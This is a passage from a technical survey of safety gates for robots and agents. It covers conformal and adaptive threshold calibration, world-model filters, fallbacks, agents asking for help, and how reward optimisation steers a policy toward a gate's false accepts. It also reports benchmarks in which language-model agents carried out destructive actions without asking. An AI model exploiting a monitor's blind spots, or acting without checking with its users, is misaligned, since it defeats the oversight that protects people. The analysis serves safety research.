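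Researchers therefore often treat a whole run as one example. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded 19 successful runs of each task, took the highest score from each run, and set the threshold at the highest of these 19 scores. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the chance of any alarm during it is at most 5%. Seo and colleagues also calibrated UNISafe's disagreement threshold on whole trajectories, but used a high quantile of each trajectory instead of its maximum, which tolerates a few unusual transitions.

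Another option is to take a single moment from each of many runs. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a driver warning system calibrated on snippets from different driving scenes. Snippets from the same new scene depend on each other, but each one alone is exchangeable with the calibration data. The error guarantee therefore holds for each warning, although errors may come in clusters. Luo and colleagues note that clustering matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. They found little correlation between failures in two real driving datasets.

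### What the guarantee covers

A threshold calibrated on successful runs limits how often the gate wrongly blocks similar runs, but not how often it accepts dangerous ones. For example, a gate that gave every run a random score would meet a 5% limit on false blocks but stop only about 5% of dangerous runs.

The surgical experiments come close to this extreme. Huang and colleagues tested a range of scores on four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, with 80 successful and 320 failed runs. They calibrated the scores below in the same way, with a 5% target. Single-camera scores use the camera on the robot's wrist.

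| Score | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| How badly the outcome fits what a world model has learned | 2.5% | 95.6% |
| How unfamiliar the current observation is | 2.5% | 61.9% |
| Changes in disagreement among three policies | 2.5% | 32.2% |
| Error of the world model's prediction | 7.5% | 19.7% |
| Spread of the world model's predictions | 0% | 4.1% |

The false-alarm rates are all low, and the one above 5% is unsurprising with only 19 calibration runs per task. But the share of failures caught ranges from almost none to almost all. Three of the five scores, including the best and the worst, use the same world model, so the gap between the best and the worst comes from how they use it. With a fixed camera, the table's best score caught only 46.2% of failures and its worst caught 1.6%. Even the best score was slow for a gate, because its average alarm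 came about a second after the failure began.

The limit on false blocks also applies only to familiar cases, so Feng and colleagues' language-model monitor could flag nearly all safe conversations in Swahili despite its 1% limit. UNISafe's calibration has the same limitation because Seo and colleagues had no labelled sample of unfamiliar transitions. They could guarantee only the share of familiar transitions that would pass.

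#### Calibrating on dangerous cases

To limit false accepts, developers can instead calibrate on dangerous examples. Luo and colleagues collect situations that turned out to be unsafe and record the safety score a predictive model had given each one. They then set the threshold so that at least 95% of new unsafe situations will trigger a warning, if these are exchangeable with the recorded ones.

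This takes few examples. A 5% limit on missed dangers needs at least 20, and Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough for a low false-alarm rate. An ordinary test with 30 examples could not certify a fixed gate to this standard, because a gate that misses 5% of dangers still has a 21% chance of catching all 30. The conformal guarantee is possible with so few examples because it is weaker. It holds on average over calibration sets, not for each threshold they produce. In Luo and colleagues' driving and grasping experiments, the share of missed dangers stayed within the limit, and false-alarm rates were below 1% in many settings.

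With too few unsafe examples, the gate has to block nearly everything. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system that relies on ranking $T$ unsafe examples and misses at most a share $\epsilon$ of dangers must have a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(1+T)\epsilon$. With nine examples and a 5% limit on missed dangers, at least half of safe situations would trigger a warning. Dangerous examples are also expensive to collect, and a new kind of danger is not exchangeable with the old ones.

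#### Averages over situations

Both kinds of guarantee are averages over situations. Suppose a delivery robot makes 90% of its runs by day and 10% at night. A gate that blocks 1% of acceptable day runs and 41% of acceptable night runs still meets a 5% limit overall. Similarly, a gate calibrated on unsafe runs could meet its overall limit on missed dangers but miss many of them at night.

Vovk, Lei and Wasserman showed that it is impossible to guarantee the error rate in every situation for arbitrary continuous distributions, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Mondrian conformal prediction partly remedies this by dividing situations into categories and setting a separate threshold for each. It requires enough examples in every category, and someone has to think of the categories in advance, so a gate calibrated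 separately for day and night could still perform badly in fog.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A fixed threshold loses its guarantee when conditions change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed adjusting the threshold continually in response to observed errors. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs the true outcome soon after each prediction, and a robot can often observe that outcome.

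A collision monitor by Lin and colleagues is a gate that works this way. At each step, the monitor predicts how much clearance beyond a minimum safe distance a car will have over the next five steps. It raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than a safety margin. Five steps later, it compares the prediction with the actual clearance and counts a miss if the prediction was too high by more than the margin.

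ACI sets the margin at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors and changes $\alpha_t$ after every step:

$$
\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the margin, and a step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01, which narrows it. The two effects balance when one step in five is a miss.

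Gibbs and Candès prove a limit that holds for any sequence of data, however it changes. If $m_T$ is the number of misses in the first $T$ steps, then

$$
\left|\frac{m_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).
$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite, so the next step cannot be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the next step must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. So $\alpha_t$ stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, which limits how far the total number of misses can be from its target.

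With $\alpha_1 = \alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the miss rate can differ from the target by up to 0.17 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 1,000. The bound therefore permits 37 misses in the first 100 steps, when the target is 20. Lin and colleagues use a version that bounds the two directions separately. It limits the excess miss rate to $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, which is five excess misses in total with these settings. A smaller step size makes the margin steadier but weakens the bound. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$ with a target of 0.1 to predict stock-market volatility over many years. With those settings, their two-sided bound rules out nothing in the first 200 steps, and a robot may finish its task in that time.

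#### Errors at the moment that matters

The larger problem is that the bound does not control when the misses occur. Suppose a robot's prediction errors shrink steadily for 80 steps, with no misses. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, $\alpha_t$ climbs from 0.2 to 1, and the margin shrinks to nothing. If the robot then enters a dangerous region where errors grow at every step, it can have 25 misses in a row before the margin becomes infinite. The miss rate over all 105 steps is 24%, well within the bound, but every miss occurs while the errors are growing.

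Some methods meet the average guarantee without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that uses the largest possible margin for the first $1-\alpha$ fraction of the steps and no margin for the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a variant that spreads the steps with no margin evenly. Liang, Ren and Chen conclude in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

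ACI responds to data, but strictly controlling the average miss rate can make the margin less reliable. Suppose conditions never change and the margin is exactly right for a 20% miss rate. Over 10,000 independent steps, chance alone would typically put the number of misses about 40 away from 2,000. ACI with a step size of 0.05 has to finish within 17 of 2,000, so it must keep moving the margin away from its correct value to compensate. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable for any method that forces the average towards its target faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Methods with a looser requirement can perform about as well as split conformal prediction under stable conditions.

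A run of accurate predictions therefore makes a safety gate less cautious. That may be reasonable if conditions change slowly, but it leaves the robot less protected against a sudden change.

#### ACoFi: applying the method to a critic

In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use ACI to adjust the threshold of a reachability critic. They consider UNISafe too conservative because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar regions even when they are safe. Their filter, ACoFi, starts with a critic trained without any measure of uncertainty and adjusts how much it relies on that critic during deployment.

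ACoFi compares the critic's estimate $Q(z_t,a_t)$ with the target $R_t$ that the critic's own update rule gives one step later, once the robot has observed the next state. The score is

$$
S_t = \max\{\,Q(z_t,a_t) - R_t,\; 0\,\}.
$$

A positive score means the critic predicted a higher safety margin before the action than after it. When such errors increase, ACoFi requires a higher predicted margin before it lets the task policy act. In tests with a simulated car and a standard safety benchmark, ACoFi had fewer safety violations than a filter with a fixed threshold.

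Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits the long-run share of steps on which the task policy's action leads to a state that the critic rates as too dangerous. It does not limit actual failures, because the target $R_t$ also depends on the critic. If the critic is consistently wrong about a situation, the estimate and the target can agree, and the score stays at zero.

### When World Models Lie

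Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, a paper from September 2026, apply ACI to an error that the robot can observe more directly. Their filter compares what the world model predicted with what the cameras then showed. It uses a world model, a value function $V$ and a safety policy like those in LatentSafe, and repeats these steps:

1. When a new image arrives, the encoder infers the current latent state $z_t$. The filter calculates its distance from the state that the world model had predicted, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert_2$, and adds it to a record of past errors.
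2. ACI converts this record into a radius $q_{t+1}$.
3. The world model predicts the latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ to which the task policy's next action would lead.
4. The filter searches for the most dangerous state within the radius:
$$
\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_z V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert_2 \le \min(q_{t+1}, q_{\max}).
$$
5. If $\bar V$ is above a threshold $\delta$, the task policy acts. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

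If the world model has predicted well, the radius is small, and the filter evaluates the action using roughly the predicted outcome. After large errors the radius is larger, and the filter evaluates the action by the worst outcome within it.

The cap $q_{\max}$ limits the radius because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. Cao and Bansal set the cap by trajectory-level calibration. For their simulated robot arm, they calculated the 90th percentile of the errors in each of 100 trajectories, then chose a cap meant to be at least as large as this percentile in 95% of new trajectories. At the start of a run, the filter has no recorded errors and uses the full cap, so it begins cautiously.

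They prove that if a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration set, then with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

$$
\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda},
$$

where $\lambda$ is the ACI step size. In the simulations, $\alpha = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.05$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}} = 0.1$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}} = 0.05$, so the limit after 100 steps is 47%, with 95% probability. For the physical robot, they set both $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ to 0.25, which makes it 62% with 75% probability. These limits are loose, and they apply to prediction errors, not to failures. The evidence for the filter is therefore mainly experimental.

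#### The slippery car

The first experiment used a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 1,500 trajectories with normal grip, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the run they illustrate, the car entered the zone at step 10 and crashed under each of the earlier filters.

UNISafe's ensemble disagreement barely changed when the car began to slip, and it stayed below the threshold until the collision. A map of the disagreement over many positions and headings showed no noticeable difference inside and outside the zone. The networks had all learned the same normal dynamics, so they made the same wrong prediction.

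ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The critic had learned from the same incorrect world model, and its successive estimates suggested that the car was getting safer. But the distance between predicted and observed latent states rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The new filter widened its radius, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

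#### The simulated robot arm

In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a globe onto a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 1,714 safe trajectories and 1,286 failures. Cao and Bansal first tested the filters under normal conditions, where the only errors were the model's natural ones. They then made predictions worse by changing how much time each prediction step represented, or by feeding the model images up to four steps old.

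Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. With the added errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it classed the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the safety policy so often that the arm stalled.

The new filter also left more tasks unfinished when predictions were worse. After the safety policy moved the arm away from the vase, the task policy had to resume from a position it had not been trained to handle. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a toppled vase, because the robot can still try again. That is true here but not for every robot, since a car that stops in traffic may be in danger.

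#### The 480 hardware runs

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a physical arm whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They collected 20 successful and 20 failed action sequences under each of three conditions, then replayed all 120 through each filter, for 480 runs. They counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it left intact.

| Condition | Result for sequences that would otherwise fail |
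|---|---|
| Familiar throws | All four filters prevented a significant number of failures |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | The new filter and UNISafe prevented many failures; LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few |
| Camera images 10 steps old | The new filter prevented many failures; the best of the others prevented half as many |

UNISafe did well on the sudden throws because the action was unfamiliar. When the images were old, each input could look ordinary even though it no longer matched what the arm was doing. In one such run, UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold and ACoFi's score stayed low, while the observed prediction error was high throughout.

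Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the recorded actions in a replay do not respond to the filter. This means UNISafe could not get stuck as it had in the simulation. The hardware results therefore show how well each filter recognises danger, but are weaker evidence about how often a robot would finish its task with the filter on.

The new filter is also slower, because it searches for the worst outcome at every step. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. This was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

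#### Limits of learning from observed errors

The filter can only react to errors that have already happened, so if the first action in a new situation is irreversible, the observation that reveals the mistake comes too late. In the car example, there were several steps between entering the slippery zone and reaching the obstacle, which gave the filter time to respond. The initial caution helps only at the start of a run.

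The error signal also depends on the encoder. If the encoder omits a hazard from the latent state, the predicted and inferred states can match while the robot is in danger. In this design, the encoder receives the world model's prediction along with the image, so a wrong prediction could influence the state used to check it.

A safety filter can invalidate its own calibration. Cao and Bansal note that their proof assumes deployment trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration ones, but when the filter intervenes, the robot takes recovery actions that may be absent from the calibration data. Calibrating on runs with the filter on would help, but changing the threshold changes when the filter intervenes, which changes the data again. Retraining the task policy causes a similar problem, and some newer conformal methods try to account for policy changes.

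## What the agent does when the gate closes

Blocking a bad action helps only if the replacement is better. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, but in 2023 a driverless car run by the company Cruise detected a collision with a pedestrian in San Francisco and then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The car moved about six metres at 11 km/h, and the state regulator said this probably made her injuries worse (Anchorage Daily News, 2023). Cruise said in its recall filing that the software chooses between pulling over and staying still after a collision, and that it could pull over when it should have stayed still.

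### Four kinds of fallback

A fallback can stop the agent, hand control to a recovery policy, plan a new course of action, or ask a person or a stronger agent. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, where nothing has gone wrong yet, from the recoverable set, where a particular fallback can still bring the system back without letting it leave the safe set. The recoverable set is usually smaller, and the gate has to close while the system is still inside it.

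Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so if a lorry is standing 60 metres ahead, braking can no longer prevent a crash. A gate that closes at this point is too late for braking, even if its prediction is correct, but changing lanes might still work. Whether a gate closes early enough therefore depends on the fallback.

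| Fallback | What must be true | Car on a motorway | Robot arm holding a load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent can stop in time, and standing still is safe | Safer on the hard shoulder than in a traffic lane, where other drivers have to avoid the car | Works if the arm and gripper can hold the load, but not if the load is already slipping |
| Recovery policy | It can cope with the situation in which the gate closed | Needs a clear path to the hard shoulder | Needs a surface that can take the load and a clear path to it |
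| Replan | The agent's model is accurate in this situation, and the search finishes in time | The car travels 60 metres during a two-second search | The model has to predict how the load will move |
| Ask | A competent helper is available, and the agent can wait safely | The car usually has to slow down or stop first | The arm can wait if its grip is secure |

An agent that asks for help always needs a second fallback to use while it waits. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a single fault can disable both the gate and the fallback. If fog blinds a car's camera, the gate may be right to close, but the car then has to find the hard shoulder with the same camera.

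The best choice also depends on the stakes. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests that a robot in a simulation may retry a failed manipulation, but a real robot holding a fragile object may have to pause immediately and wait for a person's confirmation.

### Recovery RL: a separate policy for getting out of trouble

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one policy to do the task and another to escape danger. The task policy considers only the task reward. The recovery policy tries to minimise the risk estimated by a safety critic like SQRL's. The method has four steps:

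1. Before the agent starts learning the task, the researchers collect examples of failure and use them to train the critic and the recovery policy. For one task, they used 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained failures.
2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's risk estimate is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action.
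3. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the actions the agent actually took, whichever policy chose them.
4. The task policy learns from the same experience, but with its own proposal recorded in place of the recovery action.

Without the last step, the task policy would never learn what its blocked proposals lead to. Suppose it proposes pushing a block hard, and the recovery policy backs the arm away instead. With the substitution, the task policy learns that proposing a hard push makes the arm back away, which earns no reward. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left this step out, the agent rarely completed the task.

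Because the critic discounts distant failures, the threshold determines how much time the recovery policy has to act. In one version of a block-lifting task, the discount factor was 0.85 and the threshold was 0.35, so the recovery policy may have only six steps to prevent an otherwise certain failure.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured performance by the ratio of successes to failures during training, adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was three times the next best method's, although they ran each method only three times.

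On the two simulated tasks that involved lifting a block, a version whose recovery policy planned with a learned dynamics model clearly outperformed earlier methods, while a version that used a network to choose the recovery action directly did much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

The recovery policy was already in control in 95–98% of failures on the basic block task, 27–55% when there was also a moving obstacle, and none on the physical robot. So in almost all failures on the basic block task, the critic raised an alarm but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure. In the physical robot's failures, the critic failed to detect the danger. A high percentage doesn't prove that the recovery policy was at fault, because the critic may have raised the alarm too late for any fallback to work.

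### Rescued and broken runs

A fallback can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured this directly. It added a monitor and a planner to an existing robot policy, π0.5, without changing the policy. The monitor is a critic that estimates whether the policy is still on course to finish the task. When it detects a loss of progress, the planner uses a world model to search for a short sequence of actions that would return the robot to a state from which the policy can succeed. The robot carries out the first few of these actions, then the policy resumes.

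The tests covered ten simulated kitchen tasks, with 300 pairs of runs for each. Both runs in a pair had the same starting position and random seed, but only one used the monitor and planner. The runs were identical until the monitor triggered, so any difference in outcome came from the intervention.

The policy alone would have failed in about 822 of the 3,000 runs. The monitor flagged about 773 of these (94%), along with 16% of the runs that would have succeeded. The planner rescued 369 of the flagged failures (just under half) but broke 102 of the flagged runs that would have succeeded (about 29%). Its interventions raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%.

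In general, let $q$ be the share of runs that would fail. The monitor flags a share $D$ of these, and the fallback rescues a share $r$ of those it flags. Among the runs that would succeed, the monitor flags a share $F$, and the fallback breaks a share $b$ of those. The change in the success rate is

$$
qDr - (1-q)Fb.
$$

Detection accuracy determines only $D$ and $F$. With the other figures unchanged, a perfect monitor would have raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points instead of 8.9, and a perfect planner with the existing monitor would have raised it by about 26.

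The benefit also depends on how often the policy fails without help. If the other rates stayed the same, interventions would do more harm than good once the policy failed in fewer than about 9% of runs. But those rates vary between tasks, as the table shows for four of the ten.

| Task | Success without intervention | Rescued | Broken | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 66.7% | 86 | 5 | +27.0 |
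| Put a wine bottle on a rack | 53.0% | 88 | 26 | +20.7 |
| Put a wine bottle on a cabinet | 80.3% | 9 | 12 | −1.0 |
| Turn on the stove | 98.0% | 1 | 0 | +0.3 |

The monitor had few failures to correct on the stove task, but it triggered in only 5 of 300 runs, so it did no harm. Performance on the cabinet task got slightly worse because the world model predicted successful grasps that didn't happen, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over.

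A monitor can detect most failures without its interventions raising the success rate. Crosby and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on its own successful runs and then added the same monitor and planner. On a task that involved putting a bowl in a drawer, the monitor flagged 88% of failures, about the same share as before fine-tuning. The interventions had raised the original policy's success rate from 57% to 67%, but they lowered the fine-tuned policy's from 75% to 66%.

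Crosby and colleagues also adapted LatentSafe, whose recovery policy tries to keep the robot in states from which it can still reach the goal. On the wine-rack task, it saved 7 runs that would have failed but caused 80 failures in runs that would have succeeded. Crosby and colleagues argue that such a policy offers little guidance once the robot has gone off course.

A physical robot that had to open a lunchbox succeeded in 40% of 120 runs without intervention and 60% of 50 runs with it. The monitor did not trigger in 16 of the 50, all of which succeeded. It triggered in the other 34, of which 20 still failed. Since every failure followed an alarm, a more sensitive monitor could have helped only by triggering earlier.

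### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

A robot that can't recover by itself may be able to ask a person what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model lists four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns a confidence to each option.

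KnowNo keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. With a threshold of 0.2 and confidences of 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, both remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the plastic bowl's confidence is 0.85 instead, only that bowl remains and the robot uses it.

Conformal calibration on 400 example scenarios sets the threshold so that the correct option remains at least as often as the user requires. When it remains, either it is the only option or the person can choose it. So if the person answers correctly, the robot's plan is wrong only when the threshold has excluded the correct option. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step.

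"Robots That Ask For Help" compared KnowNo with an uncalibrated method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a target. One robot sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and another handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
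| Sorting food | Uncalibrated | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never ask | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Uncalibrated | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62% | 51% | None |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials, so a person would have to be available almost all the time. In the kitchen, plans were correct more often than the 85% target, but the robot completed fewer than 85% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot can still fail to carry out a correct plan.

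The uncalibrated method used the same confidences as KnowNo and produced correct plans equally often, so those confidences were enough to reach that accuracy without calibration. But it asked more questions, and Ren and colleagues had to use a simulation to find a target that made the two methods equally accurate. When they replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E whatever their content, KnowNo still met its target in the kitchen scenarios but asked for help in 86% of them.

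### YRC-Bench: learning when to hand over control

KnowNo needs calibration examples from the situations in which the robot will work. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which an agent has to learn when to ask for help without encountering the new situations or the helper in advance. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. A "novice" policy has mastered an easier version of each environment, and an "expert" policy can handle the test version. At every step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts, so it can hand control to the expert and later take it back.

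Each step the expert takes subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step from the score. If the expert typically earns 10 points in 100 steps, its average is 0.1 points per step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, using the expert for 40 steps subtracts 40 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2 points. Danesh and colleagues combine results over a range of $\alpha$ values because users differ in how much they mind being interrupted.

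To choose a threshold without access to the expert, they simulate the handover in the training environment. They train a deliberately weak policy to play the novice and let the real novice play the expert. They keep the threshold that works best for this pair.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods. Some used simple scores based on the novice's confidence in its next action, such as the gap between its two highest action probabilities. Others used Deep SVDD, a neural network that detects unfamiliar inputs. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and the simple confidence scores significantly outperformed the more complex Deep SVDD in 10.

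However, asking at random with a well-chosen probability also beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In those cases, the scores did not help decide when to ask. Danesh and colleagues also trained a coordination policy directly in the test environment with the expert present, which an ordinary developer could not do. This policy performed much better than the best practical method in 10 environments. Choosing thresholds with perfect knowledge of the test results made little difference in most environments, so the main weakness was in the scores and the simple rules that used them.

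### Language-model agents that don't ask

Some systems have no separate gate and rely on the agent to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 300 programming and database tasks in which essential information is missing or obscured. Agents can use a tool to ask a simulated person for it. Four leading models of the time solved 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask. The benchmark penalises irrelevant questions as well as missed ones. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on a reward based on this scoring asked better questions and solved more tasks, so the skill is at least partly learnable.

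Agents may also recognise that they should ask but fail to do so. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on scenarios such as deleting a file permanently when the user had only asked for a tidy-up. Every model asked the user less often when it carried out the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tool-based test didn't show models the proposed action, so some of the difference may come from them choosing a different one. Even so, the result supports having a separate component judge each action instead of relying on the agent to stop and ask.

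### The cost of asking too often

Chow's rule for classifiers also applies to requests for help. An agent should ask when the expected penalty for a mistake exceeds the penalty for an interruption. If the penalty for dropping a load is 50 times the penalty for asking a question, the robot should ask whenever its probability of dropping the load is above 2%. *PACT* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind for household robots, dividing the penalty for asking by the penalty for an error.

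The rule is inadequate when several agents share one helper, because each question delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, continue with other work, or ask a person who is only sometimes available. An agent with other work may benefit from asking early, since it can do that work while it waits. Coordinating the agents' questions reduced total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules, although in the model the person's answers are always correct.

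Requests can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that city officials later cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company.

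A support team large enough for an average day can therefore be too small when one event closes many gates. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce unnecessary requests, but it also removes a check when a car has misjudged the junction.

### Where the fallback leaves the agent

After an intervention, the task policy may have to resume from an unfamiliar position, as it did when Cao and Bansal's filter moved the arm away from the vase. The position may be unfamiliar to the gate too. Suppose the gate was trained only on runs where an arm carried boxes from a shelf to a table. If a recovery policy puts a slipping box on the floor, the gate may then block every action the task policy proposes, or let a bad one through.

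Getting help creates the same problem. Danesh and colleagues point out that the expert's presence changes which situations the novice encounters, and the novice never trained with the expert. KnowNo's guarantee for longer tasks assumes the robot has carried out every earlier step correctly. If the robot drops an object or the person gives a wrong answer, the next decision may be unlike any in the calibration data.

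More varied data can help. Crosby and colleagues' monitor learned only from the policy's own runs, but their world model also learned from 53 minutes of human demonstrations, mostly of other tasks. Without the demonstrations, the improvement on the middle-drawer task fell from 27.0 to 14.7 percentage points.

Recovery RL addresses the problem by training its critic on the actions of both policies and updating it as they learn. In a test on a block task, performance fell when Thananjeyan and colleagues stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task, but it fell much more when they skipped the initial training on examples of failure collected in advance.

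## Why optimisation tends to find a gate's errors

A gate that works well for a fixed policy may work badly after developers train the policy to maximise reward with the gate switched on. The reason is easier to see if we treat the gate as part of the environment, so that a blocked action is an action with an unusual effect. For example, the policy outputs "drive forward" and the car brakes.

### A perfect gate costs nothing

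Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, turn this idea into a filtered decision process. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the agent carries out when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. The probability of each next state $s'$ and the reward become

$$
P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big).
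$$

An ordinary learning algorithm can train a policy in this process without any information about the gate.

Oh and colleagues call a gate perfect if it meets two conditions. The agent must carry out an action that is certain to keep it in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever, whatever the policy proposes. If the proposed action is already certain to do this, the gate must leave it unchanged. A perfect gate therefore makes no false accepts and no false blocks.

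They prove three results for training that starts in this safe set, with bounded rewards and an unchanging environment and gate. The agent never fails during training, whichever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges in the filtered one. The best policy in the filtered process, run through the same gate, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. This is because a perfect gate can output every safe action and nothing else, so choosing the best proposal amounts to choosing the best safe action.

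### An imperfect gate rewards its own errors

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The footpath is safe and gives a reward of 1. A shortcut through a busy car park is unsafe, but the gate blocks it, so the robot stops and gets 0. A shortcut across a railway line is also unsafe, but the gate wrongly allows it, and the robot gets 3. The optimal policy crosses the railway every time because this false accept gives the highest reward. The policy doesn't need to represent the gate or intend to deceive anyone to do this.

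The error rate measured in advance is a poor guide to how often a trained policy will get past the gate. If the gate blocks 999 of 1,000 unsafe shortcuts, a policy that tries them at random gets through 0.1% of the time, but one trained until it finds the remaining shortcut gets through every time.

How far the policy moves towards the railway depends on the optimisation pressure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure this pressure in two ways. In one, the policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-term reward and a smaller $\alpha$ means more pressure. In the robot example, $Q$ is just the reward for the route.

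| $\alpha$ | Footpath | Car park (blocked) | Railway (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 29% | 39% |
| 1 | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% | 98% |

Training that leads the policy to stop proposing the car park, which the gate blocks, also leads it to propose the railway, which the gate wrongly allows. *FAITH* (2026) describes a training method with a learned filter and no safety term in the task reward. It acknowledges that its safety lemma does not guarantee the deployed controller's safety, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one.

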